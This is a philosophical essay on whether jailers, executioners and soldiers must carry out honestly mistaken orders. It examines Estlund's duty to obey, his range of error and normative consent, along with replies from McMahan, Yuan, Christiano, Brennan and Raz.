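The duty Estlund describes doesn't depend on what the person who has it believes. He makes the same point about trials. Even a perfectly conducted trial may not give everyone their best evidence. Someone who grew up with the defendant might have good reason to doubt the verdict because they know the crime is incompatible with his character. Jason can weigh everything he knows, including the fact that twelve jurors disagreed with him, and justifiably conclude that the man is innocent. In Estlund's view he still has the duty, because it was the court's job to decide who is guilty and it made an honest attempt.

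So the duty holds even when Jason knows that the court is wrong, a case in which arguments from reliability fail. But obeying in that case protects nobody from a mistake by Jason and adds fifteen or twenty years to an injustice, so Estlund has to explain what is gained. His answer depends on what way of settling such questions people could accept when they disagree about who knows best.

### Who wrongs the prisoner

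Vitoria infers directly from the victim's innocence that the soldier who kills him is guilty. Estlund thinks this is a mistake, because the wrong may belong only to whoever gave the order. In a less serious case, a university registrar reads an essay and sees that the examiners, who marked it honestly, have failed a student who should have passed. She records the grade anyway. The student has a complaint, but it seems to be against the examiners rather than the registrar.

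Renzo doubts that this works for killing. If the victim's innocence is a reason for the state not to order his death, it is also a reason for the soldier not to kill him. Renzo finds it hard to see why the same reason should make the state's decision wrong but not the soldier's act. Estlund's 2025 article suggests a division of labour, in which the court weighs the reasons for and against the punishment and the jailer may not act on his own assessment of them. Someone who shares Renzo's doubt would still want to know why this division should hold when a life is at stake.

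Elizabeth's case makes the division look stranger. Estlund says that nobody at her prisoner's trial behaved badly, and in 2025 he allows that jurors who convict an innocent person may act wrongly but have an excuse. So the jurors, who sincerely believed the man was guilty, may have wronged him, while Elizabeth, who knows he is innocent and throws the switch, has not. Estlund can reply that the jurors made the decision and Elizabeth didn't, but many people will still feel that he has attributed the wrongdoing to the wrong people.

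Another objection comes from Arthur Applbaum, who studied Sanson's career in *Ethics for Adversaries* and remarked that "descriptions persist". When Elizabeth carries out a sentence, she also knowingly kills an innocent person, and the first description doesn't make the second one false. If knowingly killing an innocent person is always wrong, it is wrong when an executioner does it.

Estlund accepts that the description persists, and he uses it himself. But he denies that such acts are always wrong, citing the jailer who knowingly imprisons an innocent person and acts permissibly. Applbaum's point therefore doesn't refute him, but it does mean that Elizabeth can't say she was only operating a switch. She has to justify her act as the killing of an innocent man.

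### Whether killing is different

The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts that a just institution can sometimes permit its officials to do what would otherwise be wrong, but he thinks some acts are too objectionable for it to permit. He says it may be wrong for officials to punish a person they know to be innocent, and that it would certainly be wrong to execute him. Estlund replies that McMahan must either accept that jailers should also ignore mistaken verdicts or explain why officials should ignore them only when the penalty is death.

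Imprisonment differs from execution in that an innocent prisoner might still be cleared and freed. Estlund rules this out by stipulating that nobody will ever clear Elizabeth's prisoner. Real executioners can't know that the truth will never come out, so they still have a good reason to be more reluctant than real jailers.

McMahan could also argue that the duty to obey might be strong enough to outweigh the reasons against jailing an innocent person but too weak to outweigh the reasons against killing him. This explanation needs no special principle about death. But prison gets worse as sentences get longer, so if the reasons against killing an innocent person outweigh the duty to obey, the reasons against jailing him for sixty years may outweigh it too. Some jailers would then have to ignore the verdict. McMahan might be happy to accept this, but it is part of what Estlund said McMahan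 would have to accept.

In the *Boston Review*, Shannon French sides with the executioner. She points out that executioners aren't expected to review death penalty cases, and that freeing condemned prisoners would undermine the rule of law. When courts make a mistake, nobody tries the executioner for murder. This is good evidence about ordinary practice, but most executioners don't know which of their prisoners are innocent, and a society can have reasons not to prosecute someone who acted wrongly. French also notes that an executioner who killed someone the courts hadn't sentenced would be a murderer, which shows that an order is necessary but not that it is sufficient.

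Ryan agrees that McMahan gives too little weight to institutions, but he doesn't conclude that obedience is innocent. He argues that when a democracy obliges soldiers to fight in wars they know to be unjust, it wrongs them by creating a contradiction between their personal and institutional obligations. If Elizabeth is in a similar position, she may do something wrong whatever she chooses. This fits the guilt that a decent executioner would probably feel, but it doesn't help Elizabeth choose.

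In 2025, Estlund returned to the question of whether killing is special. He considers what he calls the Restrictive View, on which only considerations about death and injury, such as self-defence or preventing many more deaths, can justify killing someone. If this view were true, no government's authority could justify killing. To test it, he imagines that a country called Crushia invades its neighbour Nukraine to annex it, with soldiers who mostly had no choice about fighting. Using rounded figures from Russia's war in Ukraine, he supposes that at least a million invaders kill or severely injure 450,000 people. That is fewer than one victim for every two soldiers, and at any moment hardly any of the invaders is about to harm anyone. He also supposes that there would be no great bloodshed if Nukraine didn't resist.

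On these assumptions, the Restrictive View forbids Nukraine from killing most of the invaders, so in practice it would have to surrender. Estlund expects many people to reject that conclusion. He then asks whether a civilian acting without orders may kill the same soldiers to save her country's independence. If she may not, but a soldier under orders may, the order must explain the difference.

Renzo has two replies. First, losing self-government harms people's vital interests, so those interests can be weighed against the lives of invaders, but disobeying an order doesn't in itself harm anyone. Second, a condition for being allowed to do something isn't a reason to do it. In many countries people must be eighteen to drink in public, but being eighteen doesn't give them a reason to drink. These replies show that Estlund can't treat obedience as a good that outweighs an innocent life. They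 are less effective against his idea that the decision belongs to someone else. Renzo partly shares that idea, since he too thinks that a soldier must leave some weighty reasons out of his deliberation unless he is justifiably confident that the order is mistaken.

### Which mistakes bind

Luciano Venezia and Sánchez Brígido summarise Estlund's account of when mistaken orders bind soldiers in two conditions. The soldiers must be citizens of a democracy whose laws and policies tend to track what ought to be done, and their orders must result from an honest mistake about the justice of the war. They object that Estlund doesn't adequately distinguish gravely wrong orders that bind from those that don't.

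The two conditions aren't enough to make this distinction, because they concern only where an order comes from. Suppose an honest court convicts two innocent men, sending one to prison and ordering guards to torture the other. Estlund thinks the jailer may have to obey and the torturers may not, although the court was equally honest in both cases. He therefore needs the range of error, which excludes punishments that wouldn't be close to just even if the convict were guilty.

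So Estlund can separate the two orders. But a critic can still ask why Elizabeth should consider what would be just *if the man were guilty*, when she knows he isn't and that no punishment is close to what he deserves. Estlund measures the sentence against the facts as the court found them, so he already assumes that the court's finding should count for more than her knowledge.

Sánchez Brígido and Venezia also remark that few if any real democracies are likely to meet these demanding conditions. McMahan has criticised Estlund for this, but they say Estlund regards it as a virtue. That is reasonable, because if no government has ever earned the right to its soldiers' obedience, his account explains what governments would have to change. The problem is probably less serious for jailers, since criminal trials, unlike debates about war, have rules of evidence and a presumption of innocence.

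### Evidence that never reached the authority

In 2025, Estlund asks whether a soldier may obey an order to kill when the circumstances favour authority as much as possible. He lists five conditions:

1. **Conscientious authority.** The state has done all that anyone could expect to avoid fighting unjustly, so its mistake is an honest one.
2. **Informed authority.** The state has access to all the relevant and significant evidence and arguments that the soldier has, and it has assessed them.
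3. **Credible threat.** The soldier believes that the enemy soldier is in the wrong and part of a great threat, and the state justifiably believes this too.
4. **Only death removes the threat.** Everyone knows that stopping the danger means incapacitating many enemy soldiers, and that this requires killing them.
5. **Permitted when accurate.** The killing would be permissible if the enemy were fighting unjustly, as the state believes.

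A soldier can accept the third condition and still think the war is wrong. In one of Estlund's examples, the invaders are in the wrong and seem dangerous, but they are too incompetent and badly supplied to stay long. A soldier who sees this knows killing them is unnecessary.

The second condition matters most for Jason. When it holds, he would be replacing the court's assessment of the evidence with his own if he freed the prisoner. This objection to freeing the prisoner is much weaker when Jason has important evidence that the court never saw.

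It isn't clear that Estlund's 2007 examples meet this condition. In both Jason's case and Elizabeth's, the jurors heard the evidence that cleared the defendant but ignored it. The cases meet the condition only if hearing the evidence and trying to be fair counts as assessing it, even without serious thought. But then Jason has less reason to think that the court has answered his doubts. The childhood friend is a clearer exception, because he knows something the jury didn't. In 2007, Estlund used him to show that an outsider can reasonably doubt a verdict, but didn't suggest that such knowledge would cancel a jailer's duty.

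The five conditions only pick out the cases Estlund wants to discuss. They don't imply that the duty disappears when one of them fails. Later in the article, he suggests that in other cases a consideration can perhaps permit disobedience only if the agent has reason to believe that the authority didn't consider it, and only if the authority would have had no justification or excuse for its decision if it had. He offers this as one possible explanation of why a person might be released from obeying an obvious mistake.

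Applied to Jason, the rule would give results like these:

| What Jason has | Did the court consider it? | If it had, could it have had a justification or excuse for convicting? | Could it permit him to disobey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own belief in an alibi witness whom the jurors considered and disbelieved | Yes | Yes | No |
| A long friendship with the prisoner | No | Probably, since people are often wrong about their friends | Probably not |
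| A vague letter of confession from a stranger | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| An authentic prison log showing that the prisoner was in a cell during the burglary | No | No | Yes |

How certain Jason feels doesn't matter under the rule. Even if he is surer of his friend's character than of the log, decent jurors could still have convicted after hearing him praise his friend, but not after seeing the log.

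The rule also gives only a necessary condition for Jason to be permitted to disobey. A letter that left the man 66 percent likely to be guilty would remove the jurors' justification for convicting him, but it would be odd if that alone permitted Jason to release someone who is probably a burglar. Jason would presumably also need good grounds for believing that the man is innocent.

Jason can usually hand the log to the court before doing anything else. If the judges examine it and find that someone had altered the date, they have assessed everything he knows, and he is again a jailer who merely disagrees. If they refuse to look at it, he has a reason to doubt that they are still trying to get the right answer, and without that effort the order no longer meets the honest mistake standard. But courts sometimes have good reasons to exclude evidence, and Estlund said in 2007 that some of what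 an outsider knows should be kept from a jury. If the judges exclude the log under a sensible rule that applies to everyone, Jason would have to decide whether a court can honestly look after the question of guilt while refusing to consider evidence that answers it.

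## Reasonable disagreement about who knows best

Suppose Jason is right about his prisoner and understands the case better than the jurors did. Estlund thinks this alone doesn't entitle Jason to decide what happens to the man, just as cleverness alone doesn't entitle a person to govern a country. Other people have to live with Jason's decision, and they could reasonably doubt that he knows best.

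### Why knowing best is not enough

Philosophers have raised a similar point against Raz's service conception, which gives authority to those who help people act better. Kenneth Himma stated the objection in the title of a 2007 article, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen Darwall's example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following his instructions than by choosing her own investments. She may be foolish to ignore him, but he has no standing to demand that she obey or to hold her accountable if she doesn't.

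Raz replies that his account is about the power to create duties, which he distinguishes from a right to other people's obedience. In his view, a duty is an exclusionary reason that applies to people whatever they want, even if nobody else has a right that they act on it. But it seems odd to say that the client has even this kind of duty. Raz could answer that the adviser only recommends what to do if the client wants to make money, or that running her own life matters more than investing well.

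Neither answer helps much with a case that Thomas Christiano adapts from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than anyone else they could find. Following their orders slows weapons production more than refusing would, so the Nazis seem to pass Raz's test for having authority over him. But it would be perverse to say that they have any. George has a good reason to go along with them, but he owes them nothing. A court's accuracy likewise gives Jason a good reason to follow it, but doesn't by itself explain why he owes it obedience.

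Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he compared the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best with the argument "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." In *On Bosses* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he added that "What makes you boss?" can have a good answer, but "because I know best" isn't one.

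In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", provided it is true. Estlund doesn't defend majority rule by appeal to numbers either, and he thinks fairness alone isn't enough for elections or trials. He points out in *Democratic Authority* that a coin toss would be fair and much cheaper than a vote, but couldn't justify laws as well. So he needs a theory in which knowledge matters to authority but the people who know most don't automatically rule.

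### What every qualified point of view could accept

The theory starts from the *qualified acceptability requirement*, which holds that nobody has authority over other people, or may force them to comply, without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Estlund disqualifies crazy and vicious points of view, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, because otherwise a Nazi could veto any decent government. He leaves open which other views are disqualified.

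A point of view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Suppose the Pope really knows God's will. Atheists would then be wrong about religion, but Estlund doesn't think it follows that anyone may force them to live by Catholic doctrine. An atheist can doubt the Pope without being crazy or vicious, and on Estlund's view this is enough to defeat the justification for forcing them.

He uses the requirement to argue against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best:

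1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people are better than others at finding them.
3. Authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
4. People reasonably disagree about who the wiser people are.
5. So nobody has authority just because they are wiser, even if they are.

Catholics might say the Pope and his advisers know best, whereas John Stuart Mill favoured people with more education. Someone who left school at fourteen could reasonably suspect that graduates have their own blind spots. In an early paper, Estlund observes that people who find rule by experts absurd may want to reject the first step in the argument for it, that politics has right answers. His own argument doesn't require this, because he grants that the experts exist and denies only that everyone has to recognise them.

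Estlund thinks democracy and jury trials avoid the problem because they don't rank some citizens as wiser than others. He also thinks they do better than chance because many people think about the question together. He doesn't rely on Condorcet's jury theorem for this, since voters who share a prejudice can do worse than chance, and adding more of them then makes the majority even less likely to be right.

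### Normative consent

The requirement rules out some claims to authority, but it doesn't give anyone authority. Estlund still has to explain how a court could create a duty for people who never agreed to obey it. His explanation is *normative consent*, the idea that if someone would be wrong to refuse when asked to accept an authority, he is bound as though he had agreed.

In Estlund's best-known example, a plane has crashed, and a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. He refuses. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund notes that people can have moral obligations they didn't choose, such as a duty to help someone in need. But many philosophers think that nobody can have a duty to obey without consenting to it. They accept that a threat can invalidate consent, but think that nothing can invalidate a refusal.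 Estlund sees no reason why the passenger should escape a duty to obey by wrongly refusing to consent.

Normative consent doesn't work for everything. If someone wrongly refuses to lend his car, others still may not take it. Estlund thinks authority is different because it only puts a person under an obligation and doesn't interfere with his body or property. So normative consent doesn't allow the flight attendant to use force.

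Estlund then applies the idea to courts. A world without public criminal justice would have a humanitarian problem on the scale of world poverty, and everyone has some duty to help prevent that. A sensible solution is for each district to have its own courts. He adds that people's commitment to obeying their courts is important, apart from whether they actually obey. People value wedding vows and friends' promises to repay debts partly for the commitment itself. If the commitment to obey courts is important enough, anyone would be wrong to refuse it, so the courts have authority even over people who were never asked to make it.

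Edmundson (2011) objects that normative consent has too few of the virtues of consent to support political obligation. Estlund's own criticism of John Locke suggests that it leaves out people's choice. Locke thought that people consent to a state by enjoying its benefits, and Estlund replies that consent is required so that people can decide whether to be under an authority. Normative consent doesn't let them decide either. Estlund can answer that the passenger had his chance to decide and had no good reason to refuse.

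The plane crash also has a simpler explanation. The passenger already has a duty to help the injured, and the flight attendant knows where the bandages are. To test whether she also has authority, suppose she mistakenly sends him to collect luggage while someone bleeds beside him. Many people would say that he should stay and stop the bleeding. Estlund, in *Normative Consent and Authority*, says that authority is normally limited and that other considerations can outweigh it, so he could agree. But then the example gives little support to a duty to carry out mistaken orders such as Jason's.

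Jason presumably agreed to carry out the court's sentences when he took the job. Normative consent matters more for the prisoner's neighbours, who might break him out, because they never agreed to anything. It also raises the question of what Jason must commit to. Perhaps he would be wrong to refuse all commitment to the court, but not wrong to insist on an exception for prisoners he knows to be innocent. If so, the court has no authority over him in those cases.

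### From rulers to jailers

Estlund developed the argument against epistocracy for people who want to rule. A defender of the court could apply it to jailers in the following way:

1. Nobody may impose a decision on others by claiming to know better, if they could reasonably doubt the claim.
2. Other people could reasonably doubt that Jason knows better than the jury, even if he does.
3. If Jason frees the prisoner, he imposes a decision on others.
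4. So Jason may not free the prisoner on the ground that he knows better.

The third step is the weakest. Estlund compares jailers who appoint themselves judge and jury with vigilantes who appoint themselves executioner. But a jailer who stops holding a man doesn't force anyone to do anything, whereas a vigilante who punishes someone a court has acquitted clearly imposes his will on that person.

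In *On Killing Government Agents in Self-Defense*, published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines someone asking a jailer who releases a prisoner, "Who made you boss?" The jailer can answer that nobody is the boss in this case. Brennan thinks the release is justified because the jailer's judgment is correct, not because it is his.

A Catholic could defend rule by the Pope in the same way, by saying the Pope should rule because his judgments are correct, whoever he is. Brennan needs to explain why being correct would be enough for the jailer but not for the Pope. He answers that the Pope would be coercing people and the jailer would not. This is convincing if the jailer only refuses to lock the prisoner up, but less so if he secretly lets the prisoner out, because he then undoes a decision that other people made through their court and leaves them with the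 consequences.

Even if Jason may not impose his decision on others, it doesn't follow that he must carry out theirs. A passer-by has no duty to guard the prisoner, even though she has no right to decide whether he goes free. The argument rules out one justification for releasing the prisoner, but it doesn't show that Jason must keep him imprisoned. To show that, Estlund also needs normative consent or the agreement Jason made when he took the job.

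### The eyewitness exception

Estlund thinks there may be an exception for jailers with first-hand knowledge. Suppose Jason saw the crime and knows that the prisoner didn't commit it. He told the court so, but the jury convicted the man anyway. In his 2007 article, Estlund leaves open whether Jason may or even should refuse to hold the man, for example by resigning. He adds that a soldier could hardly use this exception, because nobody can see with their own eyes that a war is unjust.

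Jason is also right in Estlund's original case, where he has to obey, so the exception can't depend simply on his being right. Estlund suggests in a footnote that it could depend instead on what people can generally accept. People who disagree about religion, politics and the value of education can still agree that someone who saw the crime was better placed to judge what happened than someone who didn't, without believing that jailers are wiser than jurors.

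Estlund also says that a narrow exception could make the system as a whole more accurate. Suppose 12 jailers who claim to have seen the crime release their prisoners, and 9 of them are right. They correct 9 mistakes and make 3. If the rule instead lets jailers hold only people they know to be guilty, and 400 jailers release prisoners, 80 of them correctly, they correct 80 mistakes and make 320. Some of those jailers may know better than the courts, but other people have no agreed way of telling which ones.

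Reasonable people could accept the narrow exception for eyewitnesses and still doubt that Jason is one, because eyewitnesses often misidentify strangers and the jurors in Estlund's example heard Jason's testimony and were not persuaded. The rule would be easier to accept if it covered only jailers who had testified under oath before the verdict and who recognised someone they knew. It would also help if the rule let them step aside but not open the gate, because a jailer who lied would then free nobody.

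### A jailer who heard the confession

*The Exclusionary Power of Political Directives* (Yuan, 2023) describes a case called False Conviction. A court has sentenced Ian to life in prison for a murder he didn't commit. Samuel, the jailer, knows this because his neighbour confessed to the murder and then died in a car crash. Samuel testified for Ian, but the other evidence was overwhelming. The trial was fair, and Ian has almost no chance of an acquittal.

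Estlund's stated exception doesn't cover Samuel, who didn't see the murder. Reasonable people could reject extending it to jailers who have heard a confession, because a confession is easy to invent and a dead neighbour can't deny making one. On Estlund's view, then, Samuel should hold Ian if the court made an honest mistake.

Yuan reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Yuan first attacks what he or she calls the additive account, on which an order only gives people a pro tanto duty to weigh against everything else. If Ian's claim not to spend his life in prison outweighs Samuel's duty to obey, Samuel has to resign rather than hold him, and so does each of his replacements. Yuan compares Samuel to Mary, a civil servant who has to deposit the money for a programme that delivers hot meals to old people. The government has wrongly cut the programme's budget, and hundreds of thousands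 of old people will lose their meals. Yuan argues that if these wrongs together are at least as bad as the wrong to Ian, Mary and her replacements must resign too. Officials would then have a duty to stop the government whenever it made a serious mistake.

If the duty to obey outweighs Ian's claim, he is not permitted to escape even briefly to plead his innocence on television. Yuan also describes Robert, a guilty murderer who escapes because a gang is about to attack him and the prison authorities have ignored his warnings. He turns himself in once he is safe. Many people think Robert's escape is permissible, and courts sometimes accept a defence of necessity in such cases. But a wrongful life sentence is worse than one assault, so if the duty to obey is strong enough to keep Ian in prison, it seems strong enough to keep Robert there too.

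Yuan proposes that a legitimate verdict excludes every reason that bears on whether the verdict is justified. Ian's innocence is such a reason, so neither he nor Samuel may disobey because of it. The gang's threat does not bear on whether Robert committed murder, so it can still outweigh his duty to stay. Unlike Raz, Yuan thinks an excluded reason stops counting altogether. If Ian's innocence still required Samuel not to hold him, Yuan argues, it would be irrational for Samuel to do so knowing this.

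A defender of the additive account could reply that the duty to obey isn't equally strong in the two escapes, because Ian rejects the court's decision, while Robert accepts it and runs only from the gang. Yuan considers a related suggestion, that the strength of the duty depends on how much disobedience damages the rule of law, but objects that people would then seem to have no duty to obey when disobedience did no harm. The defender could answer that rejecting a fair verdict is objectionable in itself.

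Yuan bases the court's right to exclude these reasons on Immanuel Kant's political philosophy, and explains it with the example of a couple who separate in a place without a state. Each parent reasonably believes that the child should live mainly with them, but it would be best for the child to spend equal time with both. A rich neighbour who has known the family for years sees this and hires guards to enforce equal time. Yuan finds this objectionable even though the neighbour is right, because the neighbour forces the parents to obey his will when they are entitled to be as free as he is. The parents need one answer, but only a public authority that acts for everyone may impose it. If that authority's answer is reasonable, it settles what rights each parent has.

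In this theory, officials have authority because of their mandate, even if others would judge the question better. Yuan is also stricter than Estlund about evidence. Estlund suggested in 2025 that a reason might permit disobedience if the authority had failed to consider it. For Yuan, a verdict excludes even evidence that the court never knew about or properly refused to hear, unless the court's ignorance makes the verdict illegitimate. So finding new evidence wouldn't by itself free Samuel from the verdict.

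Yuan therefore concludes that Samuel may imprison Ian and ought to comply, though he can resign, if the law allows it, and campaign for Ian's release. Ian must serve his sentence, and the state should compensate him if he proves his innocence. Yuan admits to being uncomfortable with this conclusion.

The neighbour's guards make the custody example persuasive, but Samuel wouldn't need guards to let Ian go. Yuan answers that people can settle a dispute unilaterally without using force, and that the public has a right not to be subject to one person's decision about criminal justice. Ian, according to Yuan, has only a strong interest in an accurate verdict and can't have a right to one, because even the best courts sometimes convict innocent people. This last inference is doubtful, because no state can prevent every murder, yet everyone has a right not to be murdered. The impossibility of avoiding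 all mistakes may excuse the court that convicted Ian, but it doesn't show that a jailer who knows about the mistake can hold Ian without wronging him.

People can also reasonably disagree about whether a court is legitimate. If a legitimate verdict can bind people who reasonably doubt its legitimacy, one might ask why Ian's innocence can't bind those who doubt it. Yuan replies that a private person who enforces the truth about innocence imposes his own will on others, whereas a legitimate state acts on behalf of everyone. Someone who disobeys a legitimate verdict after reasonably misjudging its legitimacy acts wrongly, but may have an excuse.

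### Public equality

Christiano's argument from public equality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, is mainly about laws. People disagree about justice but have to live under the same rules. If they settle those rules by an equal vote, a person who disobeys treats his fellow citizens as inferiors, because he gives his own opinion more weight than theirs. Christiano thinks it matters that people can *see* that their society treats them as equals. Citizens who disagree about whether a tax is just can still see that each of them had a vote.

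On this theory, the elected assembly has authority in its own right, but courts are only instruments for carrying out and limiting its decisions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont disagrees about courts. The theory gives Samuel more room to act on his own judgment than it gives Yuan. Samuel doesn't object to the law against murder, and the legislators who passed it didn't want innocent people in prison, so he wouldn't be putting his idea of justice above theirs by refusing to hold Ian.

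But the legislators also decided that courts should determine who is guilty. If Samuel ignores this, he claims a power that other citizens don't have. So public equality gives him some reason to hold Ian, though probably a weaker one than he would have to obey a law he voted against. Beyond that, the case for obeying the court depends on how well it does its job, and Samuel can point to something important it got wrong.

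Public equality may matter more in the embezzler's case. Suppose the legislature has voted for a minimum sentence of twenty years for stealing $1,000. If Jason lets the embezzler go after five years, he replaces the majority's view of what thieves deserve with his own. This would explain why many people find it easier to say that Jason must enforce an excessive sentence than that he must imprison an innocent man.

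### Whether the acceptability requirement defeats itself

Caplan said that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came very close to a circular defence of democracy. A devout person might believe that those who know the truth should rule, and so reject Estlund's requirement of acceptability to every qualified point of view. If her point of view is qualified, the requirement seems to fail its own test. If Estlund disqualifies her because she rejects it, the requirement begins to mean acceptability to people who agree with him.

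Estlund answers that the requirement is meant to be a truth about justification, and that people who care about the truth should care about this one too. He also points out that anyone who refuses to give Nazis a veto must exclude some points of view. This shows that everyone needs a boundary, but it doesn't show that Estlund has drawn his in the right place. He could disqualify the devout person because she wants to rule people by a doctrine they reasonably reject. She would reply that by saying "reasonably" he assumes what he is trying to prove.

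The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar dilemma for theories that base legitimacy on agreement among reasonable people. Many decent people will reject a definition of "reasonable" that is strict enough to guarantee agreement, but if the definition is loose enough to include nearly everyone, reasonable people won't agree on much.

This dilemma is a bigger problem for Estlund's defence of the court than for his argument against Jason. To defeat Jason's claim to know better, Estlund needs only one reasonable person who could doubt it, and such people are easy to find on any plausible definition of "reasonable". To defend the court, he needs to show that no reasonable person could reject its claim. Someone from a town where juries have often convicted innocent people might reasonably doubt that juries do better than chance. Estlund himself says that a shared prejudice can make voters do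 worse than a coin flip. If the requirement defeats the court's claim as well, neither Jason nor the court has authority.

Brennan thinks public reason liberals should accept this position. These philosophers, who include Estlund, hold that coercion is wrong unless all reasonable people can accept its justification. So the state has to justify holding the prisoner, and any reasonable person, including the prisoner, can block the justification. Jason doesn't have to justify his refusal to anyone, because he isn't coercing anyone. In Brennan's view, Estlund reverses the burden of justification by asking Jason to prove his judgment to everyone else.

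Estlund's best reply is that people need only be able to accept the system of trials, not each verdict. Every prisoner has a motive to reject his own conviction, and if each could block it, courts could punish almost nobody. An innocent man might accept trial by jury before anyone accuses him, knowing that juries make mistakes, because he would be worse off without courts. But this defends the state's permission to hold him better than Jason's duty to help. The man could accept a system of trials that lets jailers refuse to hold people they know to be innocent, unless so many would misuse this permission that the system would stop working.

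Brennan also says he is a reasonable person who doesn't share Estlund's intuition about the jailer, so by Estlund's own standard that intuition can't support the duty to obey. Estlund could reply that the requirement applies to justifications for political power, not to every premise in a philosophical argument. This reply would work if the jailer's case only illustrated his theory, but it works less well if the theory depends on the case to justify keeping the man in prison.

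Finally, Brennan argues that a just society would want Jason to let the man go. He imagines giving his son a mistaken moral instruction. He wants his son to obey, but he wants even more for him to do what is right, and he thinks only a vicious father would prefer obedience. Estlund can agree and still say that holding the prisoner *is* right, because a fair court ordered it. But many citizens who would never give jailers general permission to release prisoners would still be glad to learn that a jailer had freed an innocent man.

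## How wrong an order may be and still bind

Even if a fair court can require Jason to hold a man he knows to be innocent, it can't require him to boil the man in oil. Estlund uses this example to show that some orders bind nobody, no matter how honestly the authority reached them.

### Estlund's range of error

To stay within Estlund's range of error, an order has to pass two tests:

1. The order must be at least close to what would be just if the facts were as the authority says.
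2. The authority's view of the facts must be at least close to a reasonable conclusion from the appropriate material.

Ten years in prison for a violent robbery could pass the first test even if the prisoner is innocent, because the test depends on what a robber would deserve. Boiling him in oil would fail it whatever he had done. A jury would fail the second test if it convicted him even though the prosecution's own witnesses agreed that he was in hospital during the robbery. Estlund thinks the jailer has no duty to carry out an order that fails either test, and probably isn't permitted to.

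Estlund applies the same tests to soldiers. Taken strictly, Walzer's view implies that a soldier is to blame for even the mildest breach of the rules of fighting, but not for joining the most criminal war. Estlund thinks how far an order departs from justice matters more than which kind of rule it breaks.

Suppose justice requires an army to give its prisoners three meals a day, and a commander orders two in order to save supplies. Estlund thinks this order is unjust but perhaps close enough to justice to bind the soldiers, once they have had whatever chance to protest they are due. An order to keep a prisoner awake for 24 hours to get information that might save lives could also be close enough, though he doesn't insist on that figure. He supposes that much of the torment and degradation American personnel inflicted on Iraqi prisoners went well beyond what an order could bind soldiers to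 do. He leaves open the possibility that torture is never a modest violation, in which case an order to torture someone briefly would be no more binding than an order to do it for a week.

Skipping a required procedure can also be a small wrong or a large one. Suppose a just war needs the approval of an international body, and a government in a hurry attacks without asking. If everyone knows the body would have approved, the order to fight may still bind. The case for obeying it is weaker if the body might have refused.

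In Estlund's harder cases, the authority has the facts wrong. Suppose a commander orders a soldier to attack a civilian whom the commander mistakes, not too unreasonably, for a combatant. Estlund thinks the soldier might have to obey, depending on the details. A government that attacks a harmless country commits a serious injustice, but its soldiers may have to fight if the government had fairly good grounds for expecting an attack. Estlund discusses the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, assuming that the political system met the honest mistake standard. A soldier with good reason to think that Iraq was no threat would still have had a duty to fight if the government's contrary belief was not too unreasonable. If the belief was utterly irrational, or the government didn't really hold it, the soldier might have been free to refuse or even required to.

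The civilian's case shows that the range of error doesn't limit how much harm an order may do. Because killing a combatant would have been just, the order counts as close to just, even though the soldier would kill someone who had done nothing to deserve it. This limit on error therefore gives the victims of factual mistakes little protection unless the mistake was unreasonable.

Estlund's examples of Jason and the embezzler fit the rule less easily than his wartime cases do. The jurors at the trial Jason watched ignored evidence that cleared the defendant. If that evidence was strong enough for Jason to *know* from watching the trial that the man is innocent, it is hard to see how the verdict could be close to a reasonable conclusion from the same evidence. If it was weaker, the verdict may satisfy the rule, but then Jason probably doesn't know that the man is innocent. The embezzler's case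 raises a similar doubt about punishment, because his twenty-year sentence is four times the longest that Estlund calls defensible.

Estlund could reply that "close" allows for large errors. Sensible jurors might overlook a decisive document in a six-week trial, and a legal system with long sentences for every crime might impose twenty years for embezzlement without anyone being cruel. But the more such errors he counts as close, the less the rule protects prisoners. The rule is easier to apply to the friend who grew up with the defendant. The friend knows something the jury was never told, so the verdict can be reasonable even if he knows it is wrong.

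### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz considers a different limit in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. His example is the addition of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. Another total could be wrong by thousands, but no one could tell without adding the numbers again.

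Suppose a clerk adds up thirty bills, one for £12.40 and the rest in whole pounds. If he gives the total as £84,310, anyone who glances at the bills can see that he has made a mistake, even if he has only dropped the 40p. If he gets the pence right but leaves out a bill for £5,000, his mistake is far larger but much harder to see.

Raz argues that authority could survive if clearly mistaken directives lost their force, though he doesn't commit himself to the view that they do. People can recognise a clear mistake without going back through the reasons the authority weighed, so they can still rely on it for everything else. It would be more disruptive if directives lost their force when they were greatly mistaken. To find out whether the clerk is wrong by thousands, his employer would have to add up the bills herself, which is the work she hired him to do. If she is worse at arithmetic than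 he is, her total will also be less reliable.

Orders can be mistaken in either way, in both, or in neither:

| Order | Is the mistake clear? | Is the mistake great? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot unarmed villagers who are walking home | Yes | Yes |
| Give prisoners two meals when a well-known rule requires three | Yes | No |
| Invade a harmless country on false but convincing intelligence | No | Yes |
| Share out supplies slightly unfairly after a complicated calculation | No | No |

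If every clear mistake cancelled the duty to obey, soldiers could ignore the order about meals. That seems to excuse disobedience too easily, since armies and offices would hardly function if people could disregard any instruction with a small, obvious fault. Cancelling the duty for every great mistake would mean that each soldier had to assess the intelligence behind an invasion before he knew whether he had to go. Estlund's rule releases soldiers only from the first of the four orders. Under it, they must still join the invasion because the intelligence is convincing, so the rule takes some account of how clear a mistake is as well as how great.

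But an unreasonable conclusion isn't always a clear mistake. A jury's verdict might be indefensible for reasons that take a month to find in 5,000 pages of accounts. Under Estlund's rule, the jailer would then have no duty to obey, but he could discover this only by doing the jury's work again.

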